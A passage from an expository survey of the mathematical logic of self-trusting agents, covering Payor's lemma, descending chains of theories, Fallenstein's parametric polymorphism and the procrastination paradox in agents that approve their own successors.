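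The rule also rejects some harmless designs. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y when T proves □Good(Y), one layer more than X requires. If T is sound, this program accepts exactly what X accepts. But X accepts the program only if T proves that □□Good(Y) implies □Good(Y) for every Y. If Y is the program that refuses chocolate, Good(Y) is refutable, and the implication becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves its own inconsistency.

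A designer could write two boxes into both the definition and the rule. The resulting program accepts itself and the one-box program, but rejects a program with three boxes. The same problem recurs with any larger number of boxes. Payor considers letting the program nest proofs to any depth, but expects this to create other difficulties.

Payor calls the change brittle and specific to the problem. It works because the designer can see where one proof search will hand over to another and can put a box there. The designer can't identify such a place in A1, the agent from the 2013 paper, because any of its ordinary actions might start another agent.

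### Proofs of fixed length

Payor also guesses that the trouble comes from asking for one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy, but notes that this claim still lacks a citation. On this view, an agent should instead show that whenever it has to decide, it will have a proof of some length to justify the decision.

For any particular number k, PA proves "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ". If there is such a proof, PA proves φ. If there is none, PA can refute the condition by checking the finitely many candidates. Löb's theorem applies only when a single proof has to cover all lengths. Payor notes that the theorem's argument fails for a family of bounded claims like these, but has no clear explanation why, and would like a formal theory that handles the right bookkeeping automatically.

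Another reader asked whether high probability could replace proof. The nth successor's risk could be provably at most εₙ, with the εₙ shrinking fast enough that the whole chain would almost certainly behave safely. Payor agreed that a realistic system may need something like this, but asked why anyone should trust the probability distribution on exactly the questions that matter for safety. Payor also expects that whatever works with probabilities can be made to work in logic.

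### Payor's lemma

Payor's name is also attached to an earlier result about a group of agents that act on proofs about each other. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because Löb's theorem supplies the proof it is looking for. Payor found this unsatisfying as a model of how a player makes a choice, and was working on models of proof in which Löb's theorem fails. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states the alternative:

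**Payor's lemma.** If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines, each of which T proves:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each member cooperate once it has proved □x → x, which means that the group will cooperate if its cooperation is provable. If every member follows this policy, line 3 holds, and everyone cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets line 4 as meaning that the group is trustworthy and line 5 as meaning that it is verifiably trustworthy. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this approach reduces the length and complexity of the proofs by roughly a factor of three compared with earlier approaches.

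The lemma needs neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, the two heaviest tools in the proof of Löb's theorem, but in PA it has the same content as that theorem. PA proves the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) → □x, and line 2 gives the converse. So □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent in PA, as are the conditions □(□x → x) → x and □x → x. A group that cooperates under one condition also cooperates under the other, and its members depend on T's reliability to the same degree.

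Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma have different consequences when □ means something other than provability, such as knowledge. Most logics of knowledge have □x → x as an axiom, because nobody can know what is false. Adding Löb's theorem to such a logic would make every sentence a theorem. Payor's lemma holds there without this problem, because □(□x → x) is always a theorem, which makes the lemma's assumption equivalent to its conclusion, x.

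### Trust, belief and probability

Abram Demski, whose thoughts on the subject Payor recommends, compares the two results by giving names to their parts:

- x is reality.
- □x is belief.
- □x → x is reliability: if x is believed, it is so.
- □(□x → x) is trust, or belief in reliability.

In these terms, Löb's theorem turns trust into belief. According to Payor's lemma, if trust in x provably implies x, then x is believed. Löb's theorem rules out trusting x without already believing it, but Demski points out that agents can use the theorem to their advantage. If they arrange matters so that believing some desirable x would make it true, and can prove this, they will believe x, which makes it true.

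One reader wanted to call □x → x "hope" instead of "reliability". The implication holds because the agents bring x about once they believe it, so it isn't evidence that their beliefs are accurate. If x is bad, the same policy is fatalism. Neither theorem distinguishes good sentences from bad ones, so the designer has to make that distinction.

Demski mainly objects that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile. An agent that thinks PA and PA+1 are both very probably sound should hardly care which it uses, yet the choice can determine whether two agents cooperate. The equivalence of trust and belief also cannot carry over to probabilities, because I can be confident that my estimate of the chance of rain is accurate and still think rain unlikely.

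Payor's lemma looks more promising here, apparently because its proof makes weaker assumptions about □. If □x means "x has a probability above 90 per cent", line 2 requires only that x is no more probable than anything it provably implies, and line 5 requires only that theorems have a probability above 90 per cent. The proof of Löb's theorem has to combine two statements that are each merely probable. If each has a probability above 90 per cent, what follows from them together is guaranteed only a probability above 80 per cent. The proof also needs D3, which would require the agent to be confident about its own confidence.

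It is unclear whether this leads to a usable theory. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* makes the claim in its title, but its author now vouches only for "some of the core intuitions". The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, lists a probabilistic version as a possibility. Demski tried to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure but was unsure the attempt followed the right analogy, because most decisions, unlike a known game, don't come with a definition of "cooperate".

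Computability is also a problem, because no program can give every theorem of PA a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0. Such a program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. An agent therefore has to use estimates that improve as it finds more proofs. Until it finds a proof of □x → x, it may give that sentence a low probability, in which case line 5 fails.

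## Theories that trust the next theory in an endless chain

Payor's rule changes what an agent has to prove but keeps its axioms the same. Another approach is to keep A1's original criterion and look for axioms that let each agent approve the next. In the hierarchy T+3, T+2, T+1, every chain of successors ended because each theory needed a smaller ordinal than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) also try chains of theories that have no last member.

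In what follows, one theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema, including the instances with a variable.

### The naive chain

Let C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on be theories with these axioms:

Cₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Cₙ₊₁.

The first agent uses C₀, its successor uses C₁, and so on, so the numbers now increase along the chain. Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because each theory's axioms mention the next theory and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin and Fallenstein.

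Every agent in this chain can approve its successor, but only because every theory in the chain is inconsistent. The quick explanation is that adding 1 to every index turns a proof in C₀ into a proof in C₁, so C₀ ends up trusting itself. It is hard to make this rigorous, because a proof may also do arithmetic with the indices. Löb's theorem gives an argument that avoids the problem. Let E be the sentence "for every n, Cₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves E. Then, for every n:

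1. Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, because Cₙ contains PA and therefore proves E.
2. Cₙ proves that if Cₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, then ⊥. This is one of its axioms.
3. Cₙ proves ⊥, from lines 1 and 2.

So if PA proves E, then E is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □E → E, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ E. Lines 1 to 3 then apply without any supposition, and every Cₙ is inconsistent.

The argument uses only the ⊥ instance of each soundness schema. It therefore also rules out an endless chain of consistent theories that each prove merely the *consistency* of the next, provided that PA can prove that they all do so. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, attribute this result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If each theory in an endless chain of consistent theories proves the next one consistent, then PA cannot prove that they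 all do.

Replacing provability with truth does not help. Tarski's theorem forbids a language to contain its own truth predicate, and the usual remedy is a hierarchy of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences containing lower ones. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* reverses the order, so that each predicate applies to sentences containing higher-numbered ones. But a truth predicate for a theory lets one prove the theory sound, so this construction implies the naive chain and therefore its contradiction. The pattern resembles Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences in which each denies the truth of all later ones.

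### A guard on each link

Marcello Herreshoff repaired the chain by attaching a condition to each link. The condition refers to ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for set theory, which are much stronger than PA and prove it sound. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". Herreshoff's theories are:

Hₙ is PA plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom: if ψ(n), then for every x, if Hₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

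If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each particular case by calculation. H₀ therefore proves ψ(0) and trusts H₁, H₁ proves ψ(1) and trusts H₂, and so on. But PA does not prove "for every n, ψ(n)", because that sentence states that ZF is consistent. So PA can't prove that every theory in the chain trusts the next, and the argument against the naive chain can no longer use line 2.

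The proof that the new theories are consistent assumes that ZF is, and it takes an odd route. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF plus the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, just as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is. Call it V, and reason in V:

1. Some number codes a contradiction in ZF. Let m be the least such number.
2. PA can check that ψ(m) is false, so the extra axioms of Hₘ add nothing. Hₘ has the same theorems as PA, and they are true.
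3. The theory before it, Hₘ₋₁, adds to PA only the soundness schema for Hₘ. By line 2 these axioms are true, so Hₘ₋₁ is sound.
4. Repeating line 3 back to the start of the chain shows that H₀ is sound.

V therefore proves every theorem of H₀. Since V is consistent, H₀ is too. H₀ proves that H₁ is consistent, and this is a "never" claim, so it is true. The same argument shows that H₂ is consistent, and so on along the whole chain. Łełyk and Walsh prove the consistency of a very similar chain in much the same way, and credit the technique to the logician Albert Visser.

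### An agent that expects its line to end

V describes a world in which ZF is inconsistent and the chain of trust breaks at m. We might hope that this world is only a device in the proof, but the agents turn out to believe in it. We can show this by running the argument against the naive chain again, with "ZF is inconsistent" in place of ⊥. Let E′ be the sentence "for every n, Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves E′. Then, for every n, Hₙ proves each of these lines:

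1. Hₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, by E′.
2. If ZF is consistent, then ψ(n) holds, and whatever Hₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. If ZF is consistent, then ZF is inconsistent, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ZF is inconsistent.

So E′ follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. Every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent that uses H₀ approves its successor, which approves the next, and so on. Outside observers who believe that ZF is consistent can see that the chain never ends, but the first agent believes that it does. It proves that some number n codes a contradiction in ZF, and at that n the soundness axioms no longer apply, so the agent that uses Hₙ has only PA. Yet for any particular generation we name, the first agent can prove that the chain doesn't end there.

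The belief is a false "sometime" claim, so H₀ is not Σ1-sound. If the agent's goal is for a bell to ring eventually, it will build a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and rings the bell if it finds one. But for goals of the form "harm never occurs", consistency is enough, and every agent in the chain is safe.

H₀ is also better than a theory that is merely consistent. V proves that H₀ is sound, so it also proves that H₀ is consistent, that H₀ plus this claim is consistent, and so on. Since V is consistent, all these iterated consistency claims are true. A program that applied the step-counting rule or Dai's rule with H₀ would therefore be a winner, as long as only a "no" counts as a loss. Both programs lost in three steps when they used PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which is merely consistent.

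This depends on the choice of guard. If ψ(n) meant that n does not code a contradiction in PA, the same four-line argument would show that every theory in the chain proves PA inconsistent. But each theory also trusts the next, which contains PA, so it would prove PA consistent too, and all the theories would be inconsistent. If ψ(n) instead meant that n does not code a contradiction in H₀, the theories would be consistent, because an inconsistent H₀ would have the same theorems as PA+m for some m, and all of those theories are sound. But H₀ would then prove its own inconsistency, and the two programs would again lose in three steps.

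### Quantified belief, one link at a time

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff count the guarded chain as meeting their demand for coherent quantified belief. Weaver proved that no consistent theory that contains PA and has mechanically recognisable axioms can meet this demand, and each Hₙ is such a theory. The two claims are compatible only because the 2013 paper states the demand for a theory and its own proofs, while the chain relates a theory to the next one. If H₀ proves "for every n, H₁ proves φ(n)", then H₀ proves "for every n, φ(n)".

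In Weaver's counterexample, H₀ proves that for every g, H₀ proves "g does not code a contradiction in H₀". The same argument would work against the chain only if we could replace the second "H₀ proves" with "H₁ proves". If g does not code a contradiction in H₀, H₁ can still confirm this by calculation. If g does code one, we know only that H₀ is inconsistent, but the argument needs H₁ to be inconsistent too. H₀ cannot prove that a contradiction in H₀ implies one in H₁, because together with its trust in H₁ this would let it prove its own consistency.

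So Weaver's theorem still holds, but the chain satisfies a weaker condition that is still useful. Every Hₙ proves that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, because PA, which Hₙ₊₁ contains, has a proof for each starting number. No successor loses this theorem, whereas one did in the old hierarchy. The theories still get weaker, since each proves the consistency of the next, which cannot prove its own consistency. But every theory in the chain proves everything that PA+1, PA+2 and each later PA+k prove.

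The weaker demand also has a strange consequence. If the machine M uses H₀ and its assistant searches for proofs in H₁, M can act as soon as the assistant signals success. But if the assistant also uses H₀, which is stronger than H₁, M still has to check the proof line by line.

### Trusting only the successor's consistency

The agents acquire their false belief because each theory trusts the next about "sometime" claims, of which "ZF is inconsistent" is one. A note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop removes this part of the trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano on the following chain:

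Fₙ is PA plus the single axiom: if ψ(n), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The guard ψ(n) now refers to contradictions in ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. The consistency proof is the same as before, except that each step back along the chain adds a consistency claim instead of a soundness schema. Each Fₙ is then sound, because Fₙ₊₁ is consistent and so the only axiom that Fₙ adds to PA is true.

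F₀ doesn't prove that ZFC is inconsistent. The four-line argument fails at line 2, because "F₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent" and "F₁ is consistent" don't together imply that ZFC is inconsistent. A consistent theory can prove such a claim even when it is false. For any generation we name, the first agent in this chain can prove that the agent there can vouch for the next. It can neither prove nor disprove that this holds for all generations, a question on which Herreshoff's first agent was mistaken.

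When safety is a "never" claim, A1 needs only to prove that the successor's theory is consistent to establish line 3 of its argument, that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which qualifies if a bounded calculation can determine whether the world survives until time t. Goals with a deadline also qualify.

This chain does not help an agent whose goal is for the bell to ring eventually. The agent cannot rule out that its successor's theory is like PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and will certify a machine whose search never ends. No agent in the chain can justify delivering the Goodstein machine either, although all of Herreshoff's agents can. Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA even if we add every true "never" claim as an axiom, and Fₙ adds only one.

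The theories lose very little strength from one generation to the next. Each Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Fₙ₊₁ itself does not prove. But logicians also measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, roughly the first ordinal from which the theory cannot prove that every descending sequence ends. These ordinals can't rise along the chain, and they can't fall forever (the same fact that ended every chain in the old hierarchy), so from some generation on they are all equal. The note offers an unchecked conjecture that they equal PA's from the start.

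A variant in the same note does without set theory. Let ψ(n) mean that n does not code a contradiction in F₀. If F₀ were inconsistent, it would have the same theorems as a theory built from PA by adding a consistency claim finitely many times. Anyone who believes PA's iterated consistency claims can therefore rule out an inconsistency in F₀. So for "never" goals, the outside observer needs no stronger assumption for endless tiling than the one that made the step-counting rule safe with PA.

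### How far sound chains can go

Fallenstein's result was already known to logicians in a different setting. According to Łełyk and Walsh, Gaifman had asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found such a sequence in which every theory is sound. Later work settles how much more than consistency each theory in such a sequence can prove about the next.

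The next step up is Σ1-soundness. There is a mechanically listed chain of Σ1-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ1-sound. Such a chain would be enough for line 3 of A1's argument when the goal is a "sometime" claim, so it covers goals that Fallenstein's chain does not.

A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where the dots stand for a mechanically checkable condition. Equivalently, it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y, not ...". Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed that no program lists an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Their theorem applies to theories much weaker than PA, but it is easiest to follow for theories that contain PA.

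Let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories containing PA, where the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent". We reason in PA plus D and let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence.

1. "From T₁ on, each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" is true. It has the form "for every n there is a proof ...".
2. T₀ is consistent with the sentence in line 1, because T₀ is 2-consistent.
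3. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent.
4. T₀ is consistent with D, from lines 2 and 3, since the sequence that starts with T₁ is itself an example of what D describes.
5. PA plus D is consistent, because T₀ contains PA.

PA plus D thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is therefore inconsistent, so PA refutes D. The argument does not work for Σ1-soundness, because a Σ1-sound theory need only be consistent with true "never" claims, and the sentence in line 1 is more complicated than a "never" claim.

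A theory that trusts another in the full sense proves that the other is 2-consistent. In any endless chain of full trust that a program can list, every theory therefore proves some falsehood, so no choice of guard could have made Herreshoff's chain sound. The same limit applies to the goal "from some day on, the machine never fails again" if an agent needs to trust its successor about all claims of that form.

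Łełyk and Walsh construct a more complicated endless chain of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. In their chain, "this sentence is an axiom of the nth theory" is a "never" claim. They also find that how complicated the formula defining the chain must be depends on how it picks out the theories. If it has to supply the code of a program that lists each theory's axioms, a "never" claim is not enough, but a formula of the form "for every x there is a y" is. Neither chain can be used for a line of machines, because if each machine computed its successor's axioms, a program could list the whole chain.

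Specialists agree that all these constructions look artificial. Łełyk and Walsh remark that descending chains generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and may be impossible to build from natural theories. Weaver called the two solutions in the 2013 paper clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he thought probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem.

### One theory and an unknown number

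The second of those solutions is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function runs the same code on data of any type. Here every agent uses the same theory, Tκ, whose language contains an extra constant, κ. The constant stands for some natural number, but no axiom specifies which one.

Tκ has the axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain κ. For every formula φ(x) it also has this axiom:

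If κ > 0, then for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

If φ contains no κ, the replacement changes nothing, and the axiom is an ordinary instance of the soundness schema for Tκ with the condition κ > 0 in front. Löb's theorem would make Tκ inconsistent only if Tκ could prove κ > 0, which it can't, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0.

They are true for every value of κ. The proof uses induction from outside the theory and assumes that PA is sound.

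1. Let κ be 0. The axioms of PA are true, and so are the new axioms, because their condition κ > 0 is false.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ(x). By line 2, φ(x) is true when κ is n.
4. Since κ − 1 is now n, φ(x) with κ − 1 in place of κ is true. So the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

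An agent can use this theory to build a copy of itself if it changes its criterion slightly. Instead of proving that an action never causes harm, it proves that the action is safe for κ steps:

At time t, perform a only if Tκ proves that if I perform a, no harm occurs in the next κ steps.

Suppose the parent spends one harmless step, at time t, building a successor that acts from time t + 1 under the same criterion. The parent reasons in Tκ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, since no harm can occur in zero steps. If κ is greater than 0, the successor acts only when Tκ proves that no harm will occur in the κ steps after t + 1. By the new axiom, no harm occurs in the κ − 1 steps after t + 1. The building step is also harmless, so no harm occurs in the κ steps from time t, which is what the parent had to prove. The successor can approve its own successor by the same proof, and no successor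 has weaker axioms than its parent.

We know from outside the theory that whatever Tκ proves is true for every value of κ. If Tκ proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is therefore safe for any number of steps, so it never causes harm. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because it treats κ as one particular number that it knows nothing about.

Consistency is not enough here, even though the goal is a "never" claim. If we build Tκ on U, the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", instead of on PA, the result is still consistent, since we can take κ to be 0. But if κ were greater than 0, everything Tκ proves about ordinary arithmetic would be true. PA would then be inconsistent, as U claims, while Tκ, which contains PA, would be consistent. This is impossible, so this version of Tκ proves that κ is 0. The agent may then do anything, because every action is safe for zero steps.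 To exclude harm at the nth step, Tκ has to remain consistent when we add the axiom that κ is n. When Tκ is built on PA, the soundness of PA guarantees this for every n.

How much mathematics these agents can use depends on what they assume about κ. Without any such assumption, Tκ proves nothing about ordinary arithmetic that PA does not already prove, because the new axioms have no effect when κ is 0. If κ is assumed to be at least 1, Tκ proves everything in PA+1, including Goodstein's theorem; if at least 2, everything in PA+2, and so on.

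A designer might therefore let agents act on proofs that assume κ ≥ m for some fixed m, but each generation would again be weaker than the last. The parent knows that its successor will prove "if κ ≥ m, this is safe for κ steps". The new axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, so the parent learns only that the successor's actions are safe if κ − 1 ≥ m. To approve the successor, it has to assume κ ≥ m + 1. Each agent can then use one level less of the hierarchy than its parent, and after m generations only PA is left.

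An agent does not need the extra assumption for harm that a calculation can detect. Suppose PA+m proves that an action never causes harm. Tκ then proves that if κ ≥ m, the action is safe for κ steps. The agent can check each remaining value of κ, from 0 to m − 1, by running the world forward that many steps. Together, these cases give a proof with no assumption about κ. So the original version of the agent, which seemed to have only PA, can use any theory PA+m to prove that a particular action is harmless.

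This division into cases doesn't work for the Goodstein machine, because no finite number of steps settles whether its bell will ring for every number. An agent that assumes κ ≥ 1 can prove that delivering the machine is safe, but its successor, which has only PA, cannot prove this.

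## The agent that leaves the task to its successor

Every agent in Herreshoff's endless chain can approve its successor, but the agents also believe some false "sometime" claims. In the procrastination paradox, such a belief makes an agent fail at a task it could finish immediately. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the logical result behind the paradox, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents it as a story about a button.

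### The argument for waiting

An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. Each day, starting with day 0, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice the next day with the same source code, so tomorrow's agent is a successor that is an exact copy of today's. The agent keeps making this choice even after it has pressed the button, since a second press does no harm.

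Let P(n) be the sentence "the agent presses the button on day n or later". The agent reasons in a theory T and follows this rule:

On day n, wait if you find a proof of P(n + 1) in T. Otherwise, press the button.

The agent can search for only a limited time each day. The limit grows daily and is always long enough to find the short argument below. We can find out what the agent does on a given day by running its program, so P(n) is a "sometime" claim.

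Suppose that T trusts itself, which means that it proves its own soundness schema. On day n the agent can then reason in T as follows:

1. On day n + 1, I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I press it, then P(n + 1).
3. If I wait, I will have found a proof of P(n + 2), by my rule.
4. If P(n + 2) is provable, then P(n + 2).
5. If P(n + 2), then P(n + 1), because any day after day n + 1 counts for both.
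6. P(n + 1), from lines 1 to 5.

This is the proof that the rule requires, so the agent waits. Each day after that, it finds the previous day's proof with the numbers increased by one and waits again, so it never presses the button.

### The faulty line

Fallenstein and Soares study agents that take a fallback action unless they find a valid proof that some other action is at least as good. Here the fallback is to press the button. To justify leaving the choice to a successor, the agent has to know that its action produces that successor, that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

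The first two assumptions are facts about the environment, and both hold for the button. Waiting produces tomorrow's agent, and a press tomorrow is as good as a press today. Since both agents use T, the remaining assumption, in line 4, is that T trusts itself. If T trusts itself, then by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

The button also gives a more direct proof of the inconsistency. The six lines work for every n, so T proves "for every n, P(n + 1)". T also proves that the agent will find the relevant instance of this proof every day. T therefore proves that the agent waits every day, which contradicts P(1).

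### A false belief that no day refutes

The agent can put off the task forever even with consistent theories, so the failure isn't always due to using an inconsistent theory, which proves everything. Suppose the agent reasons in Herreshoff's H₀ on day 0, in H₁ on day 1, and so on. If it waits on day n + 1, it has found a proof of P(n + 2) in Hₙ₊₁. Since Hₙ trusts Hₙ₊₁, line 4 holds in Hₙ, and the agent waits on day n.

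The contradiction does not follow this time. For any particular day, H₀ can prove that the agent waits on that day. To prove this for all days at once in the same way, H₀ would have to prove that every theory in the chain trusts the next, which depends on the consistency of ZF.

H₀ proves that the chain of trust breaks somewhere, which even suggests when the waiting will end. On the day it breaks, the agent would have only PA. Because PA is sound, the agent would either press the button or wait only if a press really was coming. But if ZF is consistent, the chain never breaks.

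Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. For a series that a program can list, we can see why by giving the theories to the button agent. Each theory proves that the agent or a successor will press the button, but the press never comes. In a model of such a theory, the press has to happen on a "day" greater than every natural number.

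These agents would still be safe if their goal were to avoid harm, because a consistent theory cannot prove a false claim that harm will never occur. Any such claim would be refuted on the day the harm occurred. But the belief that a press will come cannot be refuted on any day, since a thousand days of waiting are compatible with a press on day 1,001.

### When distrust gets the button pressed

If the agent uses ZFC on every day, it cannot justify line 4, so the argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC.

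More generally, if T is Σ1-sound, the agent may wait for a while but always presses the button eventually. Suppose it never did. Then it waited on day 0, so T proves P(1). Since P(1) is a "sometime" claim and T is Σ1-sound, P(1) is true. The agent therefore does press the button, which contradicts the assumption.

This guarantee holds only if pressing is the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares find a different problem in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose fallback is to carry on as it is. The machine can make a change only if it proves that the change is better than carrying on. But if its theory were inconsistent, a later version could accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule this out without proving its own theory consistent, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback.

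We can apply this to the button by reversing the rule. Suppose the agent presses on day n only if it finds a proof in T of ¬P(n + 1), which means that it would otherwise never press. If T were inconsistent, the agent would find such a proof on some later day with a long enough time limit, and press. So ¬P(n + 1) implies that T is consistent, and a consistent T does not prove ¬P(n + 1). The agent waits forever, even if T is sound. It fails because it cannot prove the true claim that no press is coming, whereas the agent that uses Herreshoff's theories falsely believes that one is.

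### Deadlines and limited trust

A deadline removes the paradox. Suppose the goal is for the agent to press the button by day 100. On day 100 the agent may wait only if it proves that a later press will meet the deadline. That is false, and a consistent theory does not prove it, so the agent presses. The agent with Herreshoff's theories still waits on all the earlier days, because each day it trusts its successor. It therefore presses only on the last day, and if the button jams then, there is no time left to repair it. This solution also requires the designer to be able to name a date.

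The designer can instead limit how many times the agent may trust a successor. Fallenstein and Soares do this with the old descending hierarchy, built on ZFC instead of PA. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can wait seven times. On day 7 it has only ZFC, and if it keeps ZFC from then on, it can no longer use the argument for waiting. If ZFC is sound, the agent is certain to press the button. But it can use this argument to justify only seven rewrites of any kind, including ones that would make it better at its job.

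In Fallenstein's endless chain, an agent using one theory can rely on proofs in the next only for "never" claims. P(n + 2) is a "sometime" claim, so the agent can't derive line 4 or use its successor's proofs to justify waiting. For the same reason, it can't justify building a robot to press a button beyond its own reach if it knows only that the robot acts on proofs that the button will get pressed.

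### A goal that counts down

In parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the theory Tκ, where κ is an unknown number. The approach combines trust in a successor with a countdown from κ to κ − 1. It worked for an agent that had to show that no harm would occur in the next κ steps.

The corresponding goal for the button is to press it within κ days, where pressing it today counts as pressing it within 0 days. Suppose tomorrow's agent proves that it will press the button within κ days of tomorrow. If κ is greater than 0, today's agent can conclude that the button will be pressed within κ − 1 days of tomorrow, which is within κ days of today. So far the argument is the same as for harm.

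The two goals differ when κ is 0. An agent whose goal is to avoid harm then has nothing to prove, but an agent whose goal is to press the button within κ days fails if it waits today. Since the axioms of Tκ are true when κ is 0, Tκ can't prove anything that is false in that case, including that waiting meets the goal. The agent therefore presses the button immediately and can't leave the task to a successor, even a reliable one.

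Simpler ways of adding time to the argument don't work. A general rule that moved every date in the successor's theorems forward by one day would be inconsistent, because it would turn the theorem "there is a t such that t = 0" into "there is a t such that t + 1 = 0". Making the goal more specific doesn't help either. If the goal is that the agent presses the button on some day without having pressed it the day before, an agent that trusts itself can use the same argument to justify waiting.

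### Discounting the future

Fallenstein and Soares also propose making the agent care when it presses. Each day has a weight, the weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the agent compares the weighted totals of what it earns. If a press on day n is worth 1/2ⁿ, pressing on day 0 earns 1 and any delay earns at most 1/2, so the agent should press immediately.

Discounting also turns the comparison between two actions into a "never" claim. After any number of days, an action's total can't exceed what it has earned plus the most that the remaining days could add. The action is at least as good as the fallback if this upper limit never falls below what the fallback has earned by any day. If the limit does fall below that amount, a finite calculation shows it, provided that the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers. Without discounting,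 a press is worth the same on any day, so the upper limit stays the same however long the agent waits.

An agent with a discounted goal can therefore use Fallenstein's chain of sound theories. Fallenstein and Soares state that this allows an endless sequence of rewrites, but they omit the details of the proof.

In return, the designer has to accept that anything far enough in the future hardly matters. This may be harmless for a button, but for a civilisation it means that surviving until some distant date and dying out the next day is almost as good as surviving forever.

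### Two puzzles with a different cause

A similar puzzle arose earlier in the theory of distributed computing. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses 2018, first presented in 1998) considers a sender that wants a receiver to learn one bit. Every message arrives after exactly five rounds. A sender that repeats the message until it gets an acknowledgement sends it ten times, while one that repeats it until it *knows* that the bit has arrived sends it five times. Since delivery is certain, sending it once should be enough, so the natural rule is to stop as soon as the sender knows that the bit will eventually arrive.

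No program can follow that rule. If the sender is going to send the message, it knows the bit will arrive, so the rule forbids it to send. If it is never going to send the message, the bit won't arrive, so the rule requires it to send. The rule appeared in a draft of a textbook that Halpern and Moses wrote with two colleagues, and they took several months to notice the problem.

Their remedy is a counterfactual test. The sender stops if it believes the bit *would* arrive even if it sent nothing more. An ordinary "if" is not enough, because "if I send nothing, the bit will arrive" counts as true whenever the sender sends something. With the counterfactual test, the sender sends exactly one message.

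The same test would not help the button agent, which already checks what will happen if it waits. Knowledge in Halpern and Moses's framework is always true, so a sender cannot wrongly know that the bit will arrive, and no program satisfies the sender's rule. The button agent relies on proofs, which can have false conclusions, so a program can follow the agent's rule and still fail.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) uses the name "procrastination paradox" for puzzles about infinite horizons. In one of them, an agent can tap a whole reservoir or maintain it for another step. If the agent believes its horizon is infinite, it maintains the reservoir at every step and never taps it. The agent can make this mistake without having a successor or using a theory that proves its own soundness.

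### Does an endless delay matter?

Even with infinitely many days, a person can see that the way to be sure the button is pressed is to press it now. An agent that misses this has not captured the human reasoning it was meant to formalise. One might object that no real machine has infinitely many days, and that many methods of reasoning give odd answers about infinite situations. If there is a known last day, the chain of successors ends and a consistent agent presses the button in time. But a designer who wants agents to approve successors without end is already asking for a system that can handle an endless sequence.

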